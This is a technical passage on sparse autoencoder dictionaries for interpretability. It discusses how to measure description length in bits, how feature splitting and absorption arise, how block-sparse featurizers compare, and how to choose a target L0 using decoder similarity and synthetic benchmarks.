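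The value-based count would be easier to defend if it predicted how many latents the model needs. To test this, one could round each token's effective count up to a whole number, keep that many of its strongest latents, and compare the prediction loss with that from keeping the same number chosen by causal effect. If both sets gave nearly the same loss as the full code, activation size would be a good enough weight for that dictionary, but if only the causally chosen set did, the effective count would miss small activations that matter. Dooms and colleagues leave causal ablation of their latents to future work, so their density figures have not yet been tested this way.

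## Computing description length in bits

L0 and the effective counts do not account for the width of the dictionary, although identifying an active latent takes more bits in a wider one. Description length includes these extra bits because it is the number of bits needed to send the code.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, explain the idea with a sender and a receiver. The sender has a network's activations and wants a friend to be able to reconstruct them within some tolerance. To do this, the sender encodes each activation with an SAE and sends the codes, along with the decoder that turns them back into approximate activations. The description length is the total:

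$$\text{DL} = \text{bits for the codes} + \text{bits for the decoder}$$

The total length of the codes grows with the number of tokens, but the sender sends the decoder only once. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore ignore the decoder when the data set is large. Among the dictionaries whose error is within the tolerance, they choose the one with the shortest description, following the minimum description length (MDL) principle, and call it an MDL-SAE. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses the same sender and receiver but measures the length of the message by the number of active latents.

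### Why the code must be readable in parts

A short message can let the friend recover the activations exactly without helping them understand those activations. If the friend has a copy of GPT-2, the sender can send the text, and the friend can run the model to get every activation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this takes at most 15.6 bits per token, far less than any SAE code.

Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such schemes by requiring independent additivity. An explanation $e$ has this property if explaining several latents together amounts to explaining each one separately:

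$$e\left(\sum_i z_i\right) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

In a linear decoder, each latent adds its own direction regardless of the other latents. A language model used as a decoder lacks this property, so a reader would have to consider how the latents interact, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs.

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that if each latent has to make sense on its own, we should compute its description length separately and add up the results.

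### Sending GPT-2's activations

Suppose a code has L0 active latents out of $D$. Naming one latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and sending its value takes another $B$ bits, so the code needs no more than about

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this calculation to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with $B = 7$, and compare the SAE with two extremes. The first sends the activation itself. The second uses a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so exactly one latent is active at a time.

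| Message | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE code, 65 of 25,000 latents active | 65 × (7 + 14.61) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation with 768 entries | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent per possible sequence | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row. That is 7 times 1,999, so the calculation appears to multiply where the formula adds. The SAE still has the shortest message. A better argument against the third scheme is that its decoder would need $50{,}257^{128}$ directions, and no data set is large enough to make the number of bits needed to send them negligible.

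The comparison with raw activations is less favourable to the SAE than it looks. The 7 bits come from 8-bit numbers without their sign, which works for latents because they are never negative. Raw activations need the sign, so they would take 6,144 bits. More importantly, the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, whereas the other two schemes are almost exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this "slightly unfair", but it accounts for most of the gap. To send a normally distributed number with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average squared error of $\delta$, an ideal code needs

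$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta} \text{ bits}$$

If we allow the raw activations the same 7% error as the SAE, each entry takes 1.92 bits, and all 768 take 1,473 bits. They would take fewer if some directions varied more than others, as they do in real networks. So the SAE's 1,405 bits are hardly an improvement on a plain lossy copy of the activation.

### Charging each latent by its firing frequency

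The bound of 1,405 bits is higher than it needs to be. It includes about 302 bits for the order of the 65 latents, which doesn't matter. It also counts as many bits for naming a common latent as for naming a rare one.

A tighter formula considers one latent at a time. For a latent with firing frequency $p$, the sender first has to say whether it fired. On average, this takes

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

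bits, the binary entropy of $p$. It is 1 bit if the latent fires on half of all tokens, and close to zero if it fires almost never or almost always. If the latent did fire, the sender adds $B$ bits for the value. Summing over latents gives

$$\text{DL} = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[h(p_i) + p_i B\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{D} h(p_i) + B \cdot \text{mean } L_0$$

If all 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 dictionary fire equally often, each has a frequency of 0.26% and an entropy of 0.0261 bits. Identifying which latents fired then takes 652 bits. An average of 65 latents fire, and encoding their values at 7 bits each takes another 455 bits, for a total of 1,107.

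Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, derive the same formula to save memory while training language models with ReLU layers. They also prove that it is an upper limit on the length of an ideal code, which can only get shorter if some values are more common than others or if entries depend on each other. But practical formats can be much longer. BitSparse uses one bit per entry to mark the zeros, which suits a layer where 7% of entries are active. For the GPT-2 dictionary, those marks alone would take 25,000 bits.

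Unequal firing frequencies also shorten the code. The table uses the earlier hypothetical dictionary, which has 16,384 latents, a mean L0 of 50 and ten latents that fire on 90% of tokens. It assumes that latents in the same row fire equally often.

| Latents | Firing frequency | Added to L0 | Bits to say which fired | Bits per firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 20% | 8 | 28.9 | 3.6 |
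| 600 | 2.5% | 15 | 101.2 | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 15 | 147.3 | 9.8 |
| 10,734 | 0.03% | 3 | 39.7 | 13.2 |

The total is 322 bits, compared with 490 if every latent fired equally often. The ten most frequent latents account for 18% of L0 but less than 2% of the 322 bits. A latent that fires on every token adds 1 to L0, but the sender only has to send its value, not the fact that it fired.

Description length therefore penalizes dense latents much less than L0 does. Smith and colleagues' frequency penalty does the opposite, since it penalizes each firing of a dense latent more heavily. Bits measure how surprising a firing is, whereas the penalty was meant to produce latents that people can interpret.

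### When splitting a feature saves bits

Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces a general latent with several more specific ones. This sometimes adds a useful distinction, but it can also waste capacity. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

They study it with two features, A and B, that are either on or off. One dictionary has a latent for each. The split dictionary has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", and the direction for "both" is the sum of the other two. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. Since the features have no strength to report, the cost is just the sum of the binary entropies. If each feature is on for 10% of tokens, the results depend on how often they occur together:

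| Overlap | Dictionary | Firing frequencies | Mean L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | A, B | 10%, 10% | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | Split | 9%, 9%, 1% | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% | A, B | 10%, 10% | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% | Split | 1%, 1%, 9% | 0.11 | 0.598 |

Splitting lowers L0 whenever the features occur together, but it lowers description length only if they overlap on more than about 2.5% of tokens, two and a half times as often as chance. That threshold seems reasonable, since a combination that occurs much more often than chance may be worth its own label.

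The preference comes entirely from coding latents separately. The two dictionaries carry the same information, so a code that considered all latents together would need the same number of bits for either dictionary. It would need 0.938 bits for the independent features and 0.595 for the overlapping ones. Separate coding comes closest to this minimum when the latents are nearly independent. In effect, description length favors dictionaries with independent latents, which may not match the network's features.

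The mammal and pig example from the introduction shows how this can go wrong. Dictionary A has the network's own features, "mammal" (20%) and "pig" (5%), and a description length of 1.008 bits. Dictionary B has "mammal other than a pig" (15%) and "pig" (5%), and a description length of 0.896 bits. Minimizing description length therefore selects the dictionary with absorption, just as minimizing L0 does.

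Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss the same situation with animals and birds, and propose to arrange latents in a tree. The sender says whether the token refers to a mammal and, only if it does, whether the mammal is a pig. This reduces the cost of dictionary A to

$$h(0.2) + 0.2 \times h(0.25) = 0.722 + 0.162 = 0.884 \text{ bits}$$

and makes it narrowly cheaper than B, even though its L0 is still higher. But a code for B could also exploit the fact that its two latents never fire together, and it would then cost 0.884 bits too. The tree favours the right dictionary only because we allow the code to use one kind of dependence and forbid another. Ayonrinde and colleagues would defend this on the grounds that people find trees natural to understand.

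Adding values to the messages changes the results again. With 7 bits per value, splitting the two independent features reduces the description length from 2.338 to 2.284 bits, because it uses 0.07 fewer bits for values and only 0.016 more elsewhere. The comparison is fair only if the strengths of A and B always rise and fall together. If they vary separately, the single value of the "both" latent can't represent them, and the split dictionary no longer reconstructs as well.

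### Choosing a dictionary for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries on the images themselves. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error. Here it was a mean squared error of 0.0150.
2. Train dictionaries with different widths and values of L0 that reach this error.
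3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely until the rounding noticeably increases the error. About 5 bits per active value was enough.
4. Compute each latent's entropy from the distribution of its rounded values, and add up the entropies.
5. Pick the dictionary with the lowest total.

The dictionary that gave the shortest description had an intermediate width and L0. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. In narrower dictionaries with a higher L0, most of the bits encoded the values of the active latents, and the latents looked like small fragments or the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis produces. In very wide dictionaries with a low L0, most of the bits encoded which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits from the data set.

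The result is encouraging, since strokes are what most people would hope to find. But the evidence for interpretability comes from inspecting samples of latents, without blind ratings, on a data set where we already know what a good answer looks like. It doesn't show that the shortest description would be the most interpretable for a language model.

The calculation also leaves out the decoder, and MNIST is small enough for that to matter. It has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. If we sent the decoder directions at 5 bits per entry, every thousand latents would add about 65 bits to the description length per image. Including the decoder would shift the optimum towards narrower dictionaries, but we can't tell how far.

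### The problem of unequal reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't be used to choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because it only works for comparing dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, raising L0 normally lowers the error, so two dictionaries with different L0s rarely have the same error. If we instead accept any dictionary below a maximum error, we will usually end up with the lowest L0 that qualifies, so the result depends mainly on the maximum we set and very little on description length.

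One way around this is for the sender to transmit the residual after the code. The residual is the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and the sender transmits enough of it to bring the total error down to an agreed level. All dictionaries are then compared at the same error, and a poor reconstruction requires extra bits.

Suppose that dictionaries with 16,384 latents reconstruct activations with 768 entries, the agreed error is 10% of the variance, and each value takes 5 bits. The figures for unexplained variance in this table are invented, and we assume that this variance is spread evenly over all dimensions.

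| Mean L0 | Variance unexplained | Which latents fired | Values | Residual | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,276 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 55% | 66 | 25 | 944 | 1,035 |
| 20 | 30% | 222 | 100 | 609 | 931 |
| 50 | 20% | 490 | 250 | 384 | 1,124 |
| 100 | 15% | 879 | 500 | 225 | 1,604 |

The total is lowest at an L0 of 20. Raising L0 up to 20 removes more bits from the residual than it adds for encoding the latents, and raising it further adds more than it removes. So description length can be used to choose an L0 at a fixed width, as long as it includes the residual.

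Minimizing description length might not select the right dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when L0 is too low, a dictionary that mixes features can reconstruct better than one with the true features. Its residual would then take fewer bits to encode. The true dictionary would be selected only if its total description length at its own L0 were lower than the mixed dictionary's.

### Charging for everything: blocks and single directions

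*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) includes the bits for both the residual and the dictionary in the description length. It uses this measure to compare SAEs with block-sparse featurizers, whose basic unit is a block of several directions. An active block's values can be positive or negative, and they describe a position within the space that the directions span. For example, one block in the vision model InceptionV1 represents curves of every orientation, whereas an SAE uses a separate latent for each small range of angles.

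A block of several directions reconstructs more than a single direction can, but it also needs more values, so neither reconstruction nor L0 gives a fair comparison. For a dictionary of $G$ blocks with $k$ active, Fel and colleagues define the description length of an activation $x$ as

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

- The first term is the cost of saying which $k$ blocks are active.
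- $L_\delta(z)$ is the cost of the values inside the active blocks.
- $L_\delta(r)$ is the cost of the residual, $r = x - \hat{x}$.
- $L(D)$ is the cost of the dictionary, shared between the $N$ tokens that use it.

The middle terms apply the formula $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ from the GPT-2 comparison to each independent direction of variation. A direction whose variance is 16 times the allowed error needs 2 bits, and one whose variance is below the allowed error needs none.

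Blocks save most on the first term. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE that chose 48 of the same 24,576 directions freely would need 497 bits. (It may not need 48, of course, since it can leave out directions that a block would include.)

The dictionary term depends heavily on $N$, the number of tokens the dictionary encodes. Fel and colleagues allow $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits for each free parameter. The dictionary in this example, for a network with 768 dimensions, has 18.8 million parameters, so it adds 187 bits per token when $N$ is 1 million but only 2.5 when $N$ is 100 million.

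To choose the allowed error, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely, then tested whether simple classifiers could still use them. Performance on classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounded activations explained less than 80% of the variance. For depth estimation, they had to explain about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of the accuracy. The main results therefore use an error of 20% (a distortion of 0.2), and the appendix repeats the analysis at 10%, 5% and 1%. Choosing a tolerance this way is better than picking a round number because it depends on what the activations are used for.

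Fel and colleagues trained three kinds of block dictionary on the last layer of DINOv3, each in 96 combinations of width, number of active blocks and block size, for 288 dictionaries in all. When the directions within a block were orthogonal, blocks with more than one direction gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity, and the best size was between two and four directions. When the directions were unconstrained, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did as well as any larger block. Description length changed little near the best size, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in any particular size.

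Other measurements also support a small block size. When Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions, the average block effectively used about three. On synthetic data made by adding together known curved shapes, the block dictionaries recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. This second result is less surprising because the data had exactly the structure that block dictionaries are designed to capture.

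Fel and colleagues' comparison may favour blocks because it compares block sizes at the same number of blocks, so a dictionary with three directions per block has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. The dictionary term adds bits for the extra directions, but it is small when $N$ is large. A stricter test would compare the best SAE of any width with the best block dictionary.

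The other detail is a smoothed formula, $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\delta)$, used to keep the optimum steady. It differs from the original formula near the allowed error. If a dictionary leaves exactly 20% of the variance unexplained, spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the original formula assigns 0 bits to the residual at a distortion of 0.2, while the smoothed one assigns 384. Dictionaries can therefore still save bits by reducing an error that the classifiers could tolerate, and larger blocks do reduce it.

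None of this shows that blocks would shorten descriptions of language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that simple blocks would fit language poorly, just as single directions seem to fit DINOv3 poorly.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) also accounts for the residual, the codes and the dictionary, but it uses penalties in the training loss instead of bit counts. An L1 penalty replaces the bit count for the codes, and another penalty depends on the largest value in each direction. These penalties resemble description lengths only loosely, because doubling a value doubles its L1 penalty but, at a fixed precision, adds only one bit to the message.

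### How precisely to send the values

Each bit added to $B$ adds one bit per active latent, so the GPT-2 dictionary takes 977 bits at $B = 5$ and 1,107 at $B = 7$. As $B$ grows, the term $B \cdot \text{mean } L_0$ dominates, and ranking dictionaries by description length becomes more like ranking them by L0. Suppose a dictionary with a million latents matched the GPT-2 dictionary's reconstruction with 50 active latents. If latents fire equally often, it would take more bits than the GPT-2 dictionary at $B = 7$ (1,137 against 1,107) but fewer at $B = 10$ (1,287 against 1,302).

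Using the same $B$ for all dictionaries is also slightly unfair. If we round each value to the nearest multiple of $w$, the average squared error per value is about $w^2/12$. With $k$ active latents and orthogonal unit directions, the total squared error is about $kw^2/12$. A dictionary with four times as many active latents therefore needs steps half as large to keep the same error, which takes one more bit per value. The MNIST procedure can account for this because it rounds more coarsely until the reconstruction gets worse, but the result then depends on how much extra error we allow.

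Rounding sets activations smaller than half a step to zero, so with a step size of 0.05, an activation of 0.0001 adds nothing to the description length. Unlike an arbitrary cutoff, the step size follows from the error we are willing to accept. Like any cutoff, though, it requires all latents to be on a common scale.

The formula with a fixed $B$ also assumes that all values are equally likely. Step 4 of the MNIST procedure avoids this assumption by using the measured distribution of the rounded values. A latent whose active values fall into four equally common bins needs 2 bits per firing, and one that always has the same value when active needs none.

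### Latents that depend on each other

Summing the bits needed to code each latent separately overestimates the total whenever latents carry information about each other. Sun and colleagues' antipodal pairs are an extreme case. If one latent of a pair fires on half of all tokens and the other fires on the rest, each has an entropy of 1 bit, so coding them separately takes 2 bits per token. One bit is enough, because whether one latent fires determines whether the other does.

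Neighbouring tokens also share information. Suppose a latent for legal text fires on 1% of tokens, in runs that average 50 tokens. Recording whether it fired takes 0.081 bits per token if each token is coded separately, but only about 0.004 if the code uses whether the latent fired on the previous token. The usual formula codes each token separately, so it assigns a topic-tracking latent like this one about 20 times as many bits as it needs, while it is accurate for a latent that fires at random with the same frequency.

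Using more of these dependencies would give a better estimate of how much information the codes contain. It would also make the measure less like a person reading latents one by one, and in the limit we would be back to sending the text. Dependencies between paired latents or within a long run seem worth using, since a reader can easily learn that two latents are opposites or that a passage is still about law. A dependence among 30 latents that only a trained compressor could find would shorten the message without making it easier to understand.

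## Setting a target L0: whether fewer active latents is better

If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, the one with the lower count or shorter message is better by every measure so far. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute this for L0, finding that latents mix features when L0 is set too low. Their clearest evidence comes from synthetic data where the true L0 is known.

### Two synthetic experiments

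The smaller data set has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each is active in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK dictionary trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained one at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution to rule out a bad start as the cause of any errors. When the first feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up part of the first feature's direction, but nothing from one another. They picked up a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative, and none when there was no correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

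Negative mixing may be the bigger problem in language, where most concepts rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

The larger data set has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. (The stated firing probabilities fall in equal steps from 34.5% to 5% and add up to only 9.9. Starting at 39% would give 11, so there is probably a misprint.) Training at an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. At 5, every latent was affected, especially those for common features.

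Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built the correct dictionary by hand and restricted it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 samples, its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary. A sparsity–fidelity plot would therefore rank the correct dictionary below one whose latents are all wrong. The same happened at other L0 values below the true L0.

Setting L0 too low early in training can cause errors that persist after L0 is raised. Dictionaries that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the right features, but those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

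### Why mixing features reduces the error

Suppose there are two features, each with a strength of 1 when active. On 40% of tokens only the first is active, on another 40% both are active, and on the rest neither is. The dictionary can use one latent per token. A latent that matches the first feature reconstructs the first group exactly but has a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.40 over all tokens. A latent that points in the direction (0.6, 0.4) has errors of 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, for an average of 0.15.

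The incentive is stronger than this example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof suggests. If one latent matches the first feature and the other points along the sum of both features, the dictionary reconstructs every token exactly with one active latent. Dictionary B in the introduction has the same arrangement, with latents for "mammal other than a pig" and "pig".

A second theorem covers any number of features. Suppose latent $i$ fires on a token where feature $j$ is also active, but the limit on active latents excludes the latent for $j$. Tilting the direction of latent $i$ slightly towards $j$ recovers some of what is missing. For a tilt of $\varepsilon$ and strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, the error on that token changes by about

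$$-2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$$

On tokens with nothing missing, the tilt adds a much smaller error, proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. With strengths of 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls by 0.198 on each token that lacks a feature and rises by 0.0099 on each token where feature $i$ is active alone. The tilt therefore reduces the total error even if tokens where feature $i$ is active alone are 19 times as common, and at any ratio a small enough tilt reduces it. So training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

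The theorem applies to TopK whenever some tokens have more than $k$ active features, even if the average is exactly $k$. If the five features in the small data set were independent, 32% of samples would have more than two active. Training a TopK dictionary with $k = 2$ would then favor mixing features, even though $k$ equals the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately and expect their BatchTopK results to carry over, but their theorem suggests that TopK needs a higher $k$.

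The theorem also predicts mixing when features are uncorrelated, but the experiment did not find it. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably explains the discrepancy. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every token. Latent $i$ then only has to correct for the difference between the feature's average on tokens where the latent fires and its average over all tokens. That difference has the same sign as the correlation.

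When L0 is too high, the latents are too loosely constrained. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents have directions (0.98, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.98). If both latents may fire on every token, they can reconstruct any combination of the features exactly, although neither latent matches a feature. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore doesn't favor the correct pair.

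### Detecting a wrong L0 from the decoder

Latents that contain part of the same feature have more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If two otherwise orthogonal latents contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same feature, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so two shares of 0.3 give a similarity of 0.09.

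In the 50-feature data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at an L0 of roughly 11 when the 50 features were represented in 40 dimensions and so overlapped. JumpReLU dictionaries gave a similar curve, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the average was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, which is the mean number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own. This is feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents to represent correlated features separately mixes them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the mixing at low L0 a version of hedging.

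### An L0 of about 200 in two language models

They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens for each. As an independent check, they used sparse probing on more than 100 tasks, training a classifier on a few latents to detect a labelled concept.

In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near the same point. Llama's similarity curve had a clear minimum, but Gemma's was almost flat above 200, with its minimum somewhere on the flat part. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the bend in the curve as the guide, which is reasonable but requires more judgement than reading off a minimum.

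On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU dictionaries also did much better at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. In a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at an L0 of 200, while others mixed more features. A single L0 can therefore be too low for some latents and too high for others.

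Most public dictionaries in their survey had an L0 below 100. That is still a common choice. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which traces model behaviour through latents, uses the dictionary with an L0 closest to 100 at each of 26 layers. Karvonen and colleagues' compromise, an L0 of 50 to 150, also lies below the bend in the Gemma and Llama curves.

Because some of the diagnostic's curves are flat over a wide range, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low. It agrees less with probing at high L0, and they tested only a few layers. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on synthetic data but took a lot of tuning on language models. The diagnostic may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers often lack labelled probing tasks.

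### Polysemanticity as a third axis

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, by Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, gives a more general account of why good reconstruction at low L0 can produce bad latents. It adds a third quantity to L0 (the rate) and squared error (the distortion). If $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions, the polysemanticity of a dictionary is

$$P = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

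A latent that matches one concept adds 0 to the sum, and one halfway between two orthogonal concepts adds 0.5.

First, requiring a lower $P$ can never reduce the lowest L0 achievable at a given error, or the lowest error achievable at a given L0. This holds for any data, because a stricter requirement only removes dictionaries from consideration. It doesn't establish whether requiring monosemantic latents increases either minimum.

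To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are orthogonal and either off or on with a strength of 1, that the dictionary has no biases, and that each latent represents a whole concept or a sum of whole concepts. A monosemantic dictionary that represents only concepts present in the input, with one latent for each, then satisfies

$$\text{mean } L_0 + \text{squared error} = \text{true } L_0$$

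because every active concept either uses one latent or leaves an error of 1. In the mammal and pig example, where the true L0 is 0.25, restricting dictionary A to an L0 of 0.20 would give it an error of 0.05. Dictionary B has no error at that L0, which no monosemantic dictionary could match.

The model also shows when a combined latent is worthwhile. Suppose there are three concepts, and a dictionary has latents for $j$ and $k$ but none for $i$. We replace the latent for $j$ with one that fires only when $i$ and $j$ are both present and represents their sum. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that exactly $i$ and $j$ are active, and likewise for other sets, this lowers the error when

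$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

The left side is how often $j$ occurs with $i$, and the right side is how often $j$ occurs without $i$. So the combined latent is better if more than half of $j$'s occurrences are with $i$.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence causes polysemanticity, and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. In this example they are right. If $i$ is active on 60% of tokens, it meets the condition of accompanying $j$ more than half the time even if the two are independent. But a rare concept can meet that condition only if it is strongly correlated with $j$, so for sparse features the two explanations mostly coincide. The absence of biases also matters, since a decoder bias could represent much of a concept that is active on 60% of tokens.

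Their toy experiment used TopK dictionaries on 20 concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts active per sample. They varied $k$ from 1 to 8 and added a penalty for polysemantic latents. As predicted, dictionaries with more monosemantic latents needed a higher L0 or had higher error. However, 20 directions in six dimensions can't all be orthogonal, so the experiment doesn't meet the assumptions behind the formula above. Every $k$ was also higher than the true L0 of 0.6. The experiment therefore supports the general tradeoff better than it supports the formula or the argument about low L0.

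The paper also claims that reducing polysemanticity without worsening the other two quantities requires different training data, rather than a better architecture or optimiser. This applies only to dictionaries that are already optimal. Real dictionaries usually aren't, so better training could still improve all three quantities at once.

### Absorption lowers L0 without raising the error

Feature absorption can also lower L0 by making latents less meaningful. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studied it in latents that detect a word's first letter, because the correct letter is known for every token. Changing the dictionaries' width or sparsity did not solve the problem.

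Hedging reduces reconstruction error when too few latents can be active, whereas absorption can lower the loss under an L0 penalty even when reconstruction is already exact. BatchTopK has no L0 penalty, so in the mammal and pig example, absorption would not lower the loss of a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 0.25.

Dictionaries for language models, however, always have some error left. A latent saved on a pig token can reduce the error on another token, so absorption still helps lower the total error. Raising L0 shrinks this benefit but never eliminates it, which would explain why Chanin et al. could not remove absorption by changing sparsity. Architecture may matter more than L0. In the SoftSAE tests at $k = 20$, the Matryoshka dictionary's absorption score was less than half that of TopK.

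Too many latents can cause a similar problem. One reply to *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post about the argument in "Sparse but Wrong", describes toy dictionaries with more latents than true features. These dictionaries learned a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle", learned duplicates, or left the extra latents dead.

### A larger synthetic test

A model with five or 50 features is much simpler than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a true L0 of 34. Some features are much more common than others, and 10,880 of them form trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. *SynthSAEBench* recommends dictionaries with 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

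Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also built this benchmark, trained five kinds of dictionary at L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched each latent to the most similar feature and used F1 to score how well the latent's firing predicted that feature. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

Matryoshka dictionaries scored best, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which choose latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed best, but their latents matched the features poorly. The benchmark therefore confirms on a larger scale that good reconstruction at a given L0 is not a reliable sign that latents match features. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the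 activations contain the information that the dictionaries failed to separate.

The results are less clear about the best L0. A higher L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so the best value depends partly on which kind of mistake matters more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for further tests, which they describe as a good setting for most of the dictionaries.

An L0 of 25 is well below the data set's true L0 of 34, but it fits the result for narrow dictionaries. Based on the benchmark's description of feature frequencies, the 4,096 most common features should account for roughly half to two thirds of all firings, or 17 to 23 of the 34, and 25 is just above that range. The true L0 of the whole data set would probably have been too high a target for these dictionaries.

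### Whether a language model has a true L0

The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* claims that the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the data. A language model would have a true L0 only if a definite number of features were active on each token. The synthetic data sets have a true L0 because their features are separate directions that are either active or not.

Real features may not be easy to count. If a network represents "animal", "dog" and "poodle" with overlapping directions, a token about a poodle could have one, two or three active features, depending on how finely we divide them. A feature that varies continuously, such as position in a sentence, has no obvious point at which it becomes inactive. Some behaviours may not correspond to a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models reasoning as variation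 in many dimensions that tends to occur with a simple cue, such as the word "wait". In this model, a sparsity penalty favours a latent for the cue and spreads the behaviour over many small values. A different L0 might then change how the dictionary divides up the behaviour without giving it its own latent.

Methods that set their own L0 do not produce an obvious value either. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares several architectures at an L0 of about 380, but Lee and colleagues' top-AFA method had an L0 of 1,184 in that comparison. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 97.0% for TopK, though these figures do not show that its latents were closer to real features.

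These objections don't refute the weaker claim that an L0 can be too low for a given dictionary. The incentive to mix features requires only that some useful latents have to be left out, not that there is an exact true L0. "About 200" is therefore best read as a lower limit for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries. Other widths, layers and training data will have other limits.

### Whether probing is a fair test

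The evidence for that limit depends on sparse probing, which favours dictionaries whose latents detect concepts people have already labelled. It doesn't penalise a dictionary for requiring someone to read 200 labels per token, and it may not reflect how well the dictionary represents rare or unfamiliar concepts. The differences are also modest, with plotted F1 scores on layer 12 of Gemma ranging from roughly 0.78 to 0.84.

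Probing scores also fell when L0 was very high, so more active latents do not always improve them. Their agreement with decoder similarity is useful because decoder similarity can be measured without labels.

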